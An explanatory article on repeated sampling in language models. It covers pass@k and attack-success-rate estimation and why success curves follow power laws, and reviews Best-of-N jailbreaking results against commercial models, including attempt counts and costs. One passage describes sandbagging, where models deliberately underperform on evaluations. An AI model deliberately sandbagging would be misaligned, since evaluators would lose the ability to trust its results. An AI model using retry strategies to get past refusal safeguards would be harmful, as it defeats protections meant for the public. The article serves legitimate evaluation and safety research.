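# Repeated sampling in AI safety: how many attempts it takes to break a safeguard or reveal a hidden capability

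## What is repeated sampling, and how is it scored?

Repeated sampling means giving a language model the same task many times and counting the task as done if any one of the answers succeeds. It works because language models answer partly at random, so a model that fails a programming problem nine times may solve it on the tenth. The same arithmetic applies to each use of the technique. Researchers use it to get better results from a model, evaluators use it to find out whether a model has a dangerous ability at all, and attackers use it to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse.

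### Where the randomness comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns those scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. The next step starts from the text with that token added. An unlikely draw near the beginning can change the rest of the answer, so the same prompt can produce a correct proof on one attempt and a wrong one on another.

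The temperature setting controls how much the draws vary. The software divides each score by the temperature T before converting the scores to probabilities, so the probability of a token with score s is proportional to exp(s/T). Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, or odds of 9 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 81 to 1, which lowers the unlikely token's probability to about 1.2%. If the temperature is doubled instead, the odds fall to their square root, 3 to 1, and that probability rises to 25%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

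A model often gives different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, though in theory it should give the same one every time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines asked the model Qwen3-235B for 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because computers round as they add, so the order of addition changes the last digits, and that order depended on how many other requests the server was handling. When the team fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the effect is especially strong in reasoning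 models, which write out long working before they answer, because a tiny early difference can change everything after it.

The best temperature depends on how many attempts the tester allows. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, and found that one mid-sized version did best at a temperature of 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with 100. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, which helps when only one of 100 has to succeed, but a tester with a single attempt wants the model's most likely answer.

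Attackers can also add randomness by changing the input. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) scrambled characters and capitalised letters at random, so that each attempt made the same harmful request in a slightly different form.

### From one attempt to many

An attempt is one sampled response, or one full run of an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps), scored as a success or a failure. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) tested a model on bug reports from real software projects and counted the model's entire exchange with its editing tools as one attempt. A case is one item in a test set, either a benign task or a harmful request.

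A verifier scores attempts at a task by checking whether each one solved the problem. Chen and colleagues wrote 164 programming problems, called HumanEval, with an average of 7.7 automatic tests each, and an attempt succeeded if it passed all the tests for its problem. For mathematics, a proof checker can serve as the verifier. For harmful requests, a judge decides whether each response counts as harmful. Hughes and colleagues had the model GPT-4o grade each response, then reviewed by hand every one it flagged. They counted a response as a success if it gave information relevant to the request, even if incomplete. A stricter judge would have counted fewer successes among the same responses.

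For a single case, p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Its value depends on the model, the case and settings such as temperature. If the attacker varies the input, p is the chance of success averaged over the variations.

One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, the probabilities multiply, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

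1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. This is below 100%, even though 100 attempts yield one success on average, because some runs of 100 contain two or three successes and others contain none. Reaching a 50% chance of at least one success takes 69 attempts, and reaching 95% takes 299. For any small p, making 1/p attempts gives roughly a 63% chance of at least one success.

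Chen and colleagues give three example problems from HumanEval that Codex solved in a single attempt with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. For these values, the formula gives the following chances of at least one success.

| Chance per attempt (p) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
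| 0.005 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| Average of the three | 36% | 63% | 80% | 99.8% |

Extra attempts barely help on the easy problem, but with enough of them the model will nearly always solve the hard one, which it seems unable to do in only a few attempts.

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent. They are if each one starts afresh from the same settings, but not if, for instance, an attacker learns from earlier refusals.

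### Pass@k, ASR@k and coverage

A test set contains many cases, each with its own p. Results on tasks are usually summarized with pass@k, the expected share of tasks solved in at least one of k attempts. Chen and colleagues took the measure from Kulal and others (2019) and made it standard for code.

The counterpart for attacks is the attack success rate at k, or ASR@k, which is the expected share of harmful requests for which at least one of k attempts gets a harmful answer. It applies to both safety tests and jailbreak tests, which *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) distinguishes. A safety test sends the harmful request unchanged and classes the response as violating or non-violating. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. A jailbreak test transforms the request with an adversarial technique and checks whether the model's behaviour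 gets worse.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, set the two definitions side by side, and they are the same quantity:

pass@k or ASR@k = the average, over all cases, of 1 − (1 − p)^k

Only the meaning of success differs. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without its k, the number of attempts per request, because the same model and requests can produce a low rate at one k and a high rate at another.

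Brown and colleagues use the term "coverage" for the fraction of problems solved by at least one of the k attempts. Its expected value equals pass@k, the average probability of solving a problem within k attempts. In any one experiment, a problem scores 1 if some attempt solved it and 0 if none did, so its expected score is the probability that at least one attempt solves it. Coverage is the average of these scores, so its expected value is the average of those probabilities. With ten attempts at each of the three problems in the table, a single experiment can only show coverage of zero, one third, two thirds or one, but the result averages 63% over many repetitions. Schaeffer and colleagues prefer to speak of an average success rate, because "coverage" suggests that each problem is either solved or not, when each has a probability of being solved.

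The formula has to be applied to each problem before the results are averaged. Averaging first would give a mean p of 36% for the three problems, and putting that into the formula would give a 99% chance of success within ten attempts. The correct figure is 63%. The first estimate is too high because the mean p doesn't reflect how rarely ten attempts solve the hard problem.

Coverage also doesn't measure the ability to find the correct answer among the attempts, which Brown and colleagues call precision. They point out that with unlimited attempts, any model that gives every possible text some probability would reach perfect coverage. Coverage is therefore meaningful only for a realistic number of attempts, and useful only to somebody who can recognise a success. Chen and colleagues measured the difference that selection makes, using a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions.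 The model solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when the answer was chosen using the automatic tests, but only 44.5% when it was chosen by the model's highest average probability per token.

### Estimating the number from a finite test

The exact value of p is unknown, so an evaluator makes n attempts at a case, counts c successes, and uses n and c to estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The crudest method is to make exactly k attempts and record whether any succeeded. This estimate is correct on average but very noisy, because each case yields only a yes or no.

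Chen and colleagues proposed a better estimator, which has become the standard one. Make more attempts than k, and ask what would have happened had the evaluator kept only k of them, chosen at random:

estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain only failures. Suppose an evaluator makes 10 attempts, sees 1 success, and wants the estimate for k = 5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, and 126 of them exclude the success, so the estimate is 50%.

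The estimator is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the test it averages to the true value. In any group of k attempts, the probability that all k fail is (1 − p)^k. The fraction in the formula is an average over all such groups, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k.

A more obvious approach is to substitute the measured success rate, c/n, for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the example this gives a lower figure, 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut consistently underestimates the true value. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, so underestimating p lowers the result by more than overestimating p by the same amount raises it. Suppose the true p is 1% and k = 100, so the right answer is 63%. An evaluator who measures p as 2% will report 87%, and one who measures it as 0% will report zero. The two errors in p are the same size, but the two reports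 average 43%.

The bias shrinks as n grows, but in Chen and colleagues' simulations some remained even when n was more than five times k. This makes comparisons unreliable. If two laboratories tested the same model at the same k, the one that made more attempts would report the better score.

Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem and values of k up to 100. C(200, 100) has 59 digits, so they also published a short program that calculates the fraction by multiplying small factors one at a time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) restates the two conditions for trusting the result: each of the n attempts must be an independent draw from the model, and n should be reasonably large relative to k. It also criticises the practice of using the number of automatic tests run on a single program as n. That number measures how thoroughly one attempt was checked and can't be used to predict what a second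 attempt would do.

Even used properly, the estimator can miss problems that the model rarely solves. If all n attempts fail, it returns zero for every k up to n, and it can't be computed for larger k. The hardest of the three problems in the table, with its p of 0.005, would produce 200 failures in a row about 37% of the time. An evaluator would then record a zero for a problem that the model would very probably solve within a thousand attempts.

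### The average attempt and the best attempt

Zeros like that matter because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide how to release a model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes such evaluations as an empirical basis for estimating the risks of deployment. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and repeated sampling is one of the simplest ways to do it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) notes that a test that works only through the input gives a lower bound on ability. This applies to repeated sampling, where one verified success shows that the model can do the task but a run of failures doesn't show that it can't.

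A model might also deliberately do worse on a test than it can, which is called sandbagging. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes an artificial version, in which researchers trained three small models to do badly or well depending on text in the prompt, such as a password. Each model kept its accuracy when given the right text, so the ability was still there. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a model that hides a dangerous ability so that it won't be restricted from one that holds back effort on safety work, such as reviewing code for security holes.

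A single-attempt score can understate the risk from an attacker who can retry. If each of 1,000 harmful requests has a 1% chance of success per attempt (p = 1%), a test that sends every request once will report that the model gave harmful help about 1% of the time. An attacker who cares about one of those requests, makes 100 attempts and keeps the best answer will get what they want 63% of the time. Both figures are correct. They differ because the test measures the average attempt, while the attacker needs only one of the 100 attempts to succeed.

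Knowing how many attempts the attacker can make would not be enough to calculate the second figure from the first. Suppose instead that 10 of the 1,000 requests succeed every time and the other 990 never do. The test still gives 1%, but the attack success rate stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes.

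## How fast does success grow for tasks and for jailbreaks?

Two experiments from 2024 measured how success grows over up to 10,000 attempts per case, one for ordinary tasks and one for harmful requests. Developers have since replaced the models in both, so the percentages are out of date, but researchers still argue about the shape of the growth curves.

### Ordinary tasks

Brown and colleagues used five sets of tasks. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems and MATH contains harder ones, and the team drew 128 problems at random from each. MiniF2F-MATH has 130 problems written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. CodeContests contains competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite contains bug reports from real software projects.

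For each problem in the first four sets, the team generated 10,000 independent attempts with each of two versions of Meta's Llama 3, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The bug reports were too long for these models, so the team used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a Chinese programming model, and stopped at 250 attempts per report to limit costs.

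Coverage rose on all five tasks. DeepSeek's model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which combined two stronger models, fixed 43% with one attempt per bug. With five attempts per bug, DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6% at a total cost of $10.80, while OpenAI's GPT-4o fixed 24% with one attempt per bug and cost $39.

Some of the sharpest gains came from very weak models. The 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open research models, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Some of that gain may be luck, since a correct final answer counted as a success even if the reasoning was wrong. Google's Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, where lucky guesses are much less likely because a program has to pass test cases.

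All eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, scored zero on CodeContests even with 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. For any one problem, 10,000 straight failures mostly rule out a success rate per attempt (p) above 0.03%, since at that rate a model would fail every attempt only about 5% of the time.

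Brown and colleagues had an answer key for the word problems. Without one, the usual ways of picking an answer stopped improving after roughly 100 attempts.

### Harmful requests

Hughes and colleagues took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and sent each one to a model repeatedly, varying it at random each time. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request as text and up to 7,200 as an image or audio. The table shows the share of requests that eventually got a harmful answer for each of four models.

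| Model | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 88% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% (Realtime version) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

When each of the 159 requests was sent once with its wording unchanged, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help on one (0.6%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro on none.

On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the successful jailbreaks took no more than 100 attempts. On Google's Gemini models, only 22% to 30% did. With 100 attempts, the attack's success rate was 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, and the GPT-4o run cost $9.

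Defences slowed the attack but did not stop it. It succeeded on 94% of requests to a small Llama model and 52% of requests to a Llama model with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking is a kind of training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Requests that took many attempts on one model also tended to take many on the others. The rank correlation between two models was typically 0.6 to 0.8, but only 0.3 to 0.5 when one of them had circuit breaking, so that defence seems to protect against a somewhat different set of requests.

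With 500 attempts at each text request, randomly varying the text raised the success rate on three models to between 3.5 and 22 times that of resending the same wording. Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the attack's success rate by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the other text models in between.

Prompts that had succeeded once often failed when reused. When the team sent the successful text prompts again, 100 times each at a temperature of 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer 46% of the time on average and Gemini 1.5 Pro only 15%. So the attack had found inputs that made a harmful answer more likely, but on most models success still depended partly on chance in sampling.

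Hughes and colleagues also checked whether the growth was regular enough to predict. They fitted a curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast the success rate after all the attempts, about 10,000 for text and 7,000 for images and audio. The forecasts missed by 4.6 percentage points on average, and they were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

### One formula for both

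Both teams described their results with the same kind of curve. Brown and colleagues took theirs from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which had used it to relate success on coding problems to the amount of computation in training. With "success" standing for pass@k or ASR@k, the formula is:

−log(success) = a·k^(−b)

The logarithm is natural. The left-hand side is zero when every case succeeds and grows as success falls, reaching 0.69 at a success rate of 50% and 4.6 at 1%. The constant a is the left-hand side's value at one attempt. The exponent b sets how fast that side shrinks with more attempts, since making ten times as many divides it by 10^b. When success is already high, −log(success) is almost equal to the share of cases still failing, so b describes how fast the remaining failures disappear.

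For Pythia-160M on MATH, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a = 6.591 and b = 0.280, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides −log(success) by 10^0.280, or about 1.9. It falls from 6.59 at one attempt to 3.46 at 10, 1.82 at 100, 0.95 at 1,000 and 0.50 at 10,000, which gives success rates of 0.14%, 3.1%, 16%, 39% and 61%. The measured rates were 0.27% at one attempt and 57% at 10,000. The formula therefore roughly matches the overall increase, but its prediction is about half the measured rate at one attempt and four points too high at 10,000.

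For text attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the fitted values are a = 3.436 and b = 0.312. With these values, the formula gives success rates of 44% at 100 attempts and 82% at 10,000. Hughes and colleagues measured 41% and 78%.

The next table lists the constants that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted and the success rates that follow from them. Their table has a row for "Claude 3.5 Opus", which looks like a mistake, because Hughes and colleagues tested Claude 3 Opus and announced a result of 92% for it. The table here labels that row "Claude 3 Opus".

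| Model | Cases | a | b | Formula at 100 | Formula at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | MATH | 8.026 | 0.194 | 4% | 26% |
| Pythia 160M | MATH | 6.591 | 0.280 | 16% | 61% |
| Pythia 410M | MATH | 5.524 | 0.286 | 23% | 67% |
| Pythia 1B | MATH | 5.452 | 0.315 | 28% | 74% |
| Pythia 2.8B | MATH | 4.104 | 0.336 | 42% | 83% |
| Pythia 6.9B | MATH | 4.255 | 0.348 | 42% | 84% |
| Pythia 12B | MATH | 4.113 | 0.370 | 47% | 87% |
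| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Harmful requests | 6.296 | 0.256 | 14% | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Harmful requests | 6.158 | 0.303 | 22% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmful requests | 3.436 | 0.312 | 44% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | Harmful requests | 3.639 | 0.395 | 55% | 91% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Harmful requests | 2.630 | 0.448 | 72% | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | Harmful requests | 3.637 | 0.492 | 69% | 96% |

The exponents overlap, ranging from 0.19 to 0.37 for the mathematics problems and from 0.26 to 0.49 for the jailbreaks. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute both curves to a small share of very hard cases. Llama 3 8B is missing from the table because its failures disappeared faster than a power law allows, and Brown and colleagues found that the formula fitted poorly for the same model on MiniF2F-MATH.

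Two models with a similar b can need different numbers of attempts to reach the same success rate. Pythia 1B on mathematics and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on harmful requests have almost the same exponent, 0.315 and 0.312. By the formula, a 50% success rate takes about 700 attempts for Pythia and about 170 for Claude, because Claude has a smaller a. When two curves share an exponent, the ratio between the numbers of attempts they require stays roughly constant at every success rate, here about four. For an attacker limited to 200 attempts, that ratio matters more than the exponent.

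Brown and colleagues thought that models from one family had curves with the same slope, differing only in their position along the axis. The fits for Pythia don't quite match this, since b nearly doubles from the smallest model to the largest. Some of that increase may come from the fitting, because a slightly higher a can offset a slightly higher b. But if larger models really do have larger exponents, extra attempts close the remaining gap faster for a strong model than for a weak one.

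### How much the overlap proves

Neither experiment fitted curves for both mathematics problems and jailbreaks on the same model. The mathematics rows describe small research models attempting problems that were mostly too hard for them, while the jailbreak rows describe commercial products whose developers had trained them to refuse.

The range for Pythia isn't the range for tasks in general either. Any two points on a curve give a rough exponent, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their −log(success) values divided by the logarithm of the ratio of attempts. For Pythia-160M, the measured end points give 0.26, close to the fitted 0.28. Brown and colleagues' other results give about 0.13 for Gemma-2B on CodeContests, 0.21 for DeepSeek's model on the bug reports, and 0.54 for the smaller Llama 3 on MATH, where coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. The last value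 is uncertain because, at 98.44%, only two of the 128 problems were still unsolved. Even so, the exponents for tasks run from well below the jailbreak figures to slightly above them, so the exponent for almost any attack could fall within that range.

An attempt also meant something different in each experiment. Brown and colleagues sent the same problem each time, so the answers varied only through the model's random sampling, while Hughes and colleagues changed the input as well. When Hughes and colleagues kept the input fixed, the curves were flatter on every model they tested. The jailbreak exponents therefore describe a model under one particular attack. Resampling an unchanged harmful request would be a closer match for the mathematics results, and it would have had smaller exponents.

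The two studies also differ in when they stopped sampling. Brown and colleagues made all 10,000 attempts at every problem, even after some had succeeded. Hughes and colleagues stopped working on a request once it had produced a harmful answer. If that happened on attempt 600, the record holds one success in 600 attempts, which gives only a rough estimate of p. To draw the average curve, Hughes's team shuffled the order of attempts in such records many times. Shuffling moves the success to a random position, on average around attempt 300, so the shuffled runs tend to succeed sooner than the real one did, and the early part of the curve comes out too high.

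Human review had the opposite effect, lowering the measured success rate. If the automatic judge wrongly flagged a response, the attack on that request could stop, and the request was recorded as unbroken when a reviewer later rejected the response. Hughes and colleagues attribute the flattening of the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 at large k to this, and say the flattening wrongly suggests a limit. The same problem may also partly explain why the formula overshoots the measured result at 10,000 attempts by 2 to 5 points for all four models in the first table. It can't be the whole reason, because the formula also overshoots for Pythia-160M, where no such review took place.

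Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge the early stopping and regard it as a second-order correction. That seems fair for the broad finding that both kinds of success keep growing slowly over thousands of attempts, but the early stopping could matter when comparing exponents as close as 0.31 and 0.35.

### Newer models and other attacks

Work from 2026 treats the exponent as a property of the attack, the model and the judge together. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used HarmBench's 159 requests to test three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, a later OpenAI model. One was the random text variation from 2024. Another, ADV-LLM, uses a trained model to write text that weakens the target's refusals. ADV-LLM succeeded more often with a single attempt, but random variation had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

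This result shows that ranking attacks or defences by single-attempt scores can mislead. A developer who focused on blocking ADV-LLM because it was the more dangerous method at k = 1 would have left open the attack that works better for anyone willing to try 15 times. The result comes from one model and one judge, so it shows that the order can reverse, but not how often.

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, compares how likely Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, was to answer each harmful prompt safely with and without an adversarial string added. The string changed this probability for the prompts on which the model had been safest, which changed the constants governing how success grows when the number of attempts, k, is large. An attack of this kind can therefore change how fast success grows as well as the success rate on the first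 attempt.

Attacks are also hard to compare because an attempt isn't a fixed amount of effort. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that sharing test sets and judges doesn't equalise the attackers' resources. Many evaluations keep each method's original search settings, so one attack may have had far more calls to the target than another in the same table. *Fair ASR* compares attacks that have the same number of calls.

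Counting calls leaves out the work an attacker does elsewhere, such as running a second model to write the prompts. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, measured effort in arithmetic operations instead. They compared four types of attack, one of them based on repeated sampling, across several model families and sizes. Attacks that reword the prompt tended to be the most effective for a given amount of computation, ahead of those that search for adversarial text by numerical optimisation. Misinformation was typically easier to obtain than other kinds of harmful content, so an average over a mixed set of requests can hide large differences between kinds of content.

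Wang and colleagues also fitted a saturating exponential, a curve that climbs quickly and then levels off at a ceiling, which can be below 100%. The power law has no such ceiling, so if it held indefinitely, repeated attempts would eventually succeed on every request. The two curves can look similar over a short range of attempt budgets, and the choice between them matters most for an attacker with far more attempts than anyone has tested.

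The most direct challenge to a fixed exponent comes from *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), a study of five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Biroli varied each prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent it inside the model, and set the noise so that the typical attempt succeeded 1% to 5% of the time. One set of tests used 100 variations of each prompt with 300 answers to each, and another used 10,000 variations with one answer to each. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, without settling at any value.

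Part of that rise comes from the way Biroli measures it. The exponent in the table above describes the fall in −log(success), while Biroli's describes the fall in the share of prompts still unbroken. That share hardly moves at first, when nearly all the prompts are unbroken, so its exponent starts near zero even when the 2024 formula is exactly right. With the constants for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Biroli's exponent would climb from about 0.06 at two attempts to 0.28 at 10,000, but it could never exceed b, which is 0.312. None of the 2024 fits could produce a climb to 2.

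How far this carries over to larger models is uncertain. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the models in the study, the share of unbroken prompts dropped below one in 1,000 after a few hundred attempts. The test set had only 400 prompts, so the steepest part of the curve depends on the last few to break. When Biroli repeated the analysis with stricter labels, as many as 43 of the 400 prompts remained unbroken after all 10,000 attempts, and the exponent still rose throughout. Running out of prompts therefore doesn't fully explain the drift.

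## Why do both curves look like power laws?

On a single case, the chance that every attempt fails drops much faster than the failure rate did across the whole test sets in the 2024 experiments. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which decays exponentially because each extra attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. With p = 1%, it falls from 37% after 100 attempts to 0.004% after 1,000. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.3, which is typical of the fitted curves, the same increase in attempts only halves the remaining failures.

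Schaeffer and colleagues drew a separate curve for each mathematics problem and each harmful request. Every curve fell exponentially, but for nearly every model the average over the same cases fell as a power law. They presented it as a puzzle that the average could have a different shape from all the curves that go into it. The individual curves were almost bound to look exponential, because each depends only on the numbers of successes and attempts for that case, and the standard estimator turns any such counts into a nearly exponential curve.

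### How the hard tail slows the average

Suppose half the cases in a test set have a p of 10% and the other half a p of 0.1%. After 50 attempts, the model has solved nearly all of the easy half but only about 5% of the hard half, so 48% of the whole set remains unsolved. Almost all the remaining cases are hard, so the unsolved share takes about another 700 attempts to halve. The unsolved share of the whole set therefore falls fast and then slowly, even though the share within each half falls by a constant percentage with each attempt. A third group with an even lower p would add a third, slower phase. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) describes a similar succession of phases for a program that learns by memorising examples, where rare examples correspond to hard cases.

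A real test set has a whole range of values of p. Write f(p) for their density, so that f(p) dp is the share of cases whose chance of success lies between p and p + dp. Averaging the chance of failure over all the cases gives:

share unsolved after k attempts = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

For small p, the chance that a case remains unsolved after k attempts, (1 − p)^k, is close to e^(−kp), so it depends on how p compares with 1/k. A case with p = 10/k has about a 0.005% chance of remaining unsolved, while a case with p = 0.1/k has about a 90% chance. The share unsolved after k attempts is therefore roughly the share of cases with p below 1/k, which is 1% at 100 attempts and 0.01% at 10,000. As k grows, the curve depends on a smaller and harder part of the test set.

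The result is a power law if this hard tail thins out at the right rate. Each time the threshold drops to a tenth of its value, the share of cases below it has to shrink by a factor of 10^b. A density proportional to p^(b−1) near zero has this property. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gets the exact result with one substitution. Put f(p) = C·p^(b−1) into the integral, where C is a constant, and write p as z/k:

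∫ e^(−kp) · C·p^(b−1) dp = C · k^(−b) · ∫ e^(−z) · z^(b−1) dz = C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

For large k, the integral over z is a fixed number for each b, given by the gamma function Γ(b), so only the factor k^(−b) depends on k. For exponents between 0 and 1, the rough rule about cases below 1/k overstates the unsolved share by at most 13%.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved the connection in both directions, using −log(success), which is almost equal to the unsolved share once success is high:

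- If f(p) ≈ C·p^(b−1) as p approaches 0, then −log(success) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b) for large k.
- If −log(success) ≈ A·k^(−b) for large k, then f(p) ≈ (A/Γ(b))·p^(b−1) as p approaches 0.

The average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of cases near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). The rest of the distribution has no effect on b.

The second theorem requires that no case have a p of exactly zero, because otherwise the success rate would level off below 100%. The proof also assumes that the density is continuous at zero. This strictly excludes exponents below 1, for which the density grows without limit as p approaches zero. Karamata's Tauberian theorem, an older result, covers those exponents too if the conclusion is stated for the share of cases with p below a small threshold instead of for the density.

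When b is 1, the density is flat near zero. For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a test set, exactly 1/(k + 1) of the cases remain unsolved on average after k attempts. When b is below 1, cases are concentrated near zero, and more so the smaller b is. All 13 exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to the two experiments are below 0.5, so if the power law holds, very hard cases were common for all of those models.

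Some distributions of p produce no power law. If p has a minimum above zero, the curve ends in exponential decay, however widely the other values are spread. Schaeffer and colleagues derived this for a uniform distribution and for a density proportional to 1/p, each with a minimum above zero. Once k is much larger than 1 divided by the minimum, there are no harder cases left to slow the decline of the average.

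### A worked example

Suppose p follows a Beta(0.5, 1) distribution. Its density is 0.5/√p, which is proportional to p^(−0.5), so b is 0.5. The mean is 1/3, and the share of cases with p below any threshold t is √t. For comparison, a test set in which every case has a p of exactly 1/3 has the same mean.

| Attempts (k) | Share of Beta cases with p below 1/k | Beta cases unsolved | Unsolved if every p is 1/3 |
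|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 32% | 27% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 10% | 8.8% | practically none |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 2.8% | practically none |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.89% | practically none |

Both sets get the same score on a test with one attempt per case. After 100 attempts, the unsolved share is about 2 × 10^(−18) in the second set and 8.8% in the Beta set. After 10,000 attempts, it is still 0.89% in the Beta set. In the last three rows, each tenfold increase in attempts divides the Beta set's unsolved share by √10, or about 3.2, because the exponent is 0.5.

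The cases still unsolved after 100 attempts are mostly very hard ones. About 85% of them have a p below 1%, though such cases make up only 10% of the whole set.

### The check against the two experiments

To see whether real test sets have such a tail, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated p for each of the 128 MATH problems with each Pythia model, and for each of the 159 HarmBench requests with each model in the jailbreak experiment. The highest p in a set was often only about 0.01 or 0.1. With one exception, the values had a tail towards zero that looked like a power law. They then calculated the exponent from the fitted distribution of p and compared it with the exponent from a line fitted to the success curve. The two agreed closely for mathematics and less closely for jailbreaks. The researchers attributed the weaker agreement to the jailbreak experiment stopping at the first success.

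This is good evidence that the explanation fits the data, but it is a weaker test than it may seem. Both exponents come from the same counts of successes, so they were likely to agree if the assumed family of distributions was flexible enough. The theorems also concern p close to zero, where even 10,000 attempts usually produce no successes, so the shape of the distribution there has to be extrapolated from the fit.

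The theorems also describe large k, when success is close to 100%, but several of the fitted curves never got that high. By its fitted formula, the smallest Pythia model would solve only 26% of the problems with 10,000 attempts. When k is much smaller than 1/p for every case, success grows in proportion to k, so −log(success) falls by a fixed amount, about 2.3, with each tenfold increase in attempts. A power law would divide it by a fixed factor instead. The hard tail therefore explains the later part of a curve well, but not why the same formula should fit the beginning.

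The exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose success rate rose faster than a power law allows. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, every one of the 159 requests succeeded within the attempts allowed, so no group of very hard requests was left to hold the average back. On each individual request, the model followed the same exponential rule as the others. (Hughes and colleagues' figure of 94% for a small Llama model is lower, probably because of their human review.)

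On any finite test set in which every p is above zero, the average must eventually decay exponentially, as it did for Llama, because once the other cases have succeeded it depends on the single hardest case. Biroli showed this by drawing random subsets from the 400 harmful prompts in his study. Each subset followed the common curve until its own hardest prompt determined the average, and larger subsets stayed on the curve for longer. The Llama result could therefore mean either that there was no request the model refused almost every time, or that 159 requests were too few to include one.

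### A model with correlated attempts

A few months before Schaeffer and colleagues, Levi (2024) explained the curves in much the same way in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*. Levi assumed that the chance of failure per attempt follows a Beta distribution and fitted the result to Brown and colleagues' data for mathematics and code. The parameter corresponding to b was typically about 0.35. Levi also included a ceiling below 100%, since some models may never solve certain problems.

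The same paper offers another explanation that needs no hard cases. It assumes that every case has the same p but that the attempts resemble one another, so each attempt adds less than the one before. The i-th attempt counts as only i^(−κ) of an independent attempt, where κ measures how quickly the attempts become redundant. With κ = 0.5, 100 attempts count as about 19 independent ones, and 10,000 count as about 199. With κ = 1, the effective number of independent attempts grows like the logarithm of the actual number, k, and the chance that every attempt fails becomes a power law in k. This explanation also matched the language-model curves well. Levi found correlated attempts in a separate experiment where a small image generator repeatedly tried to reproduce 400 pictures of clothing.

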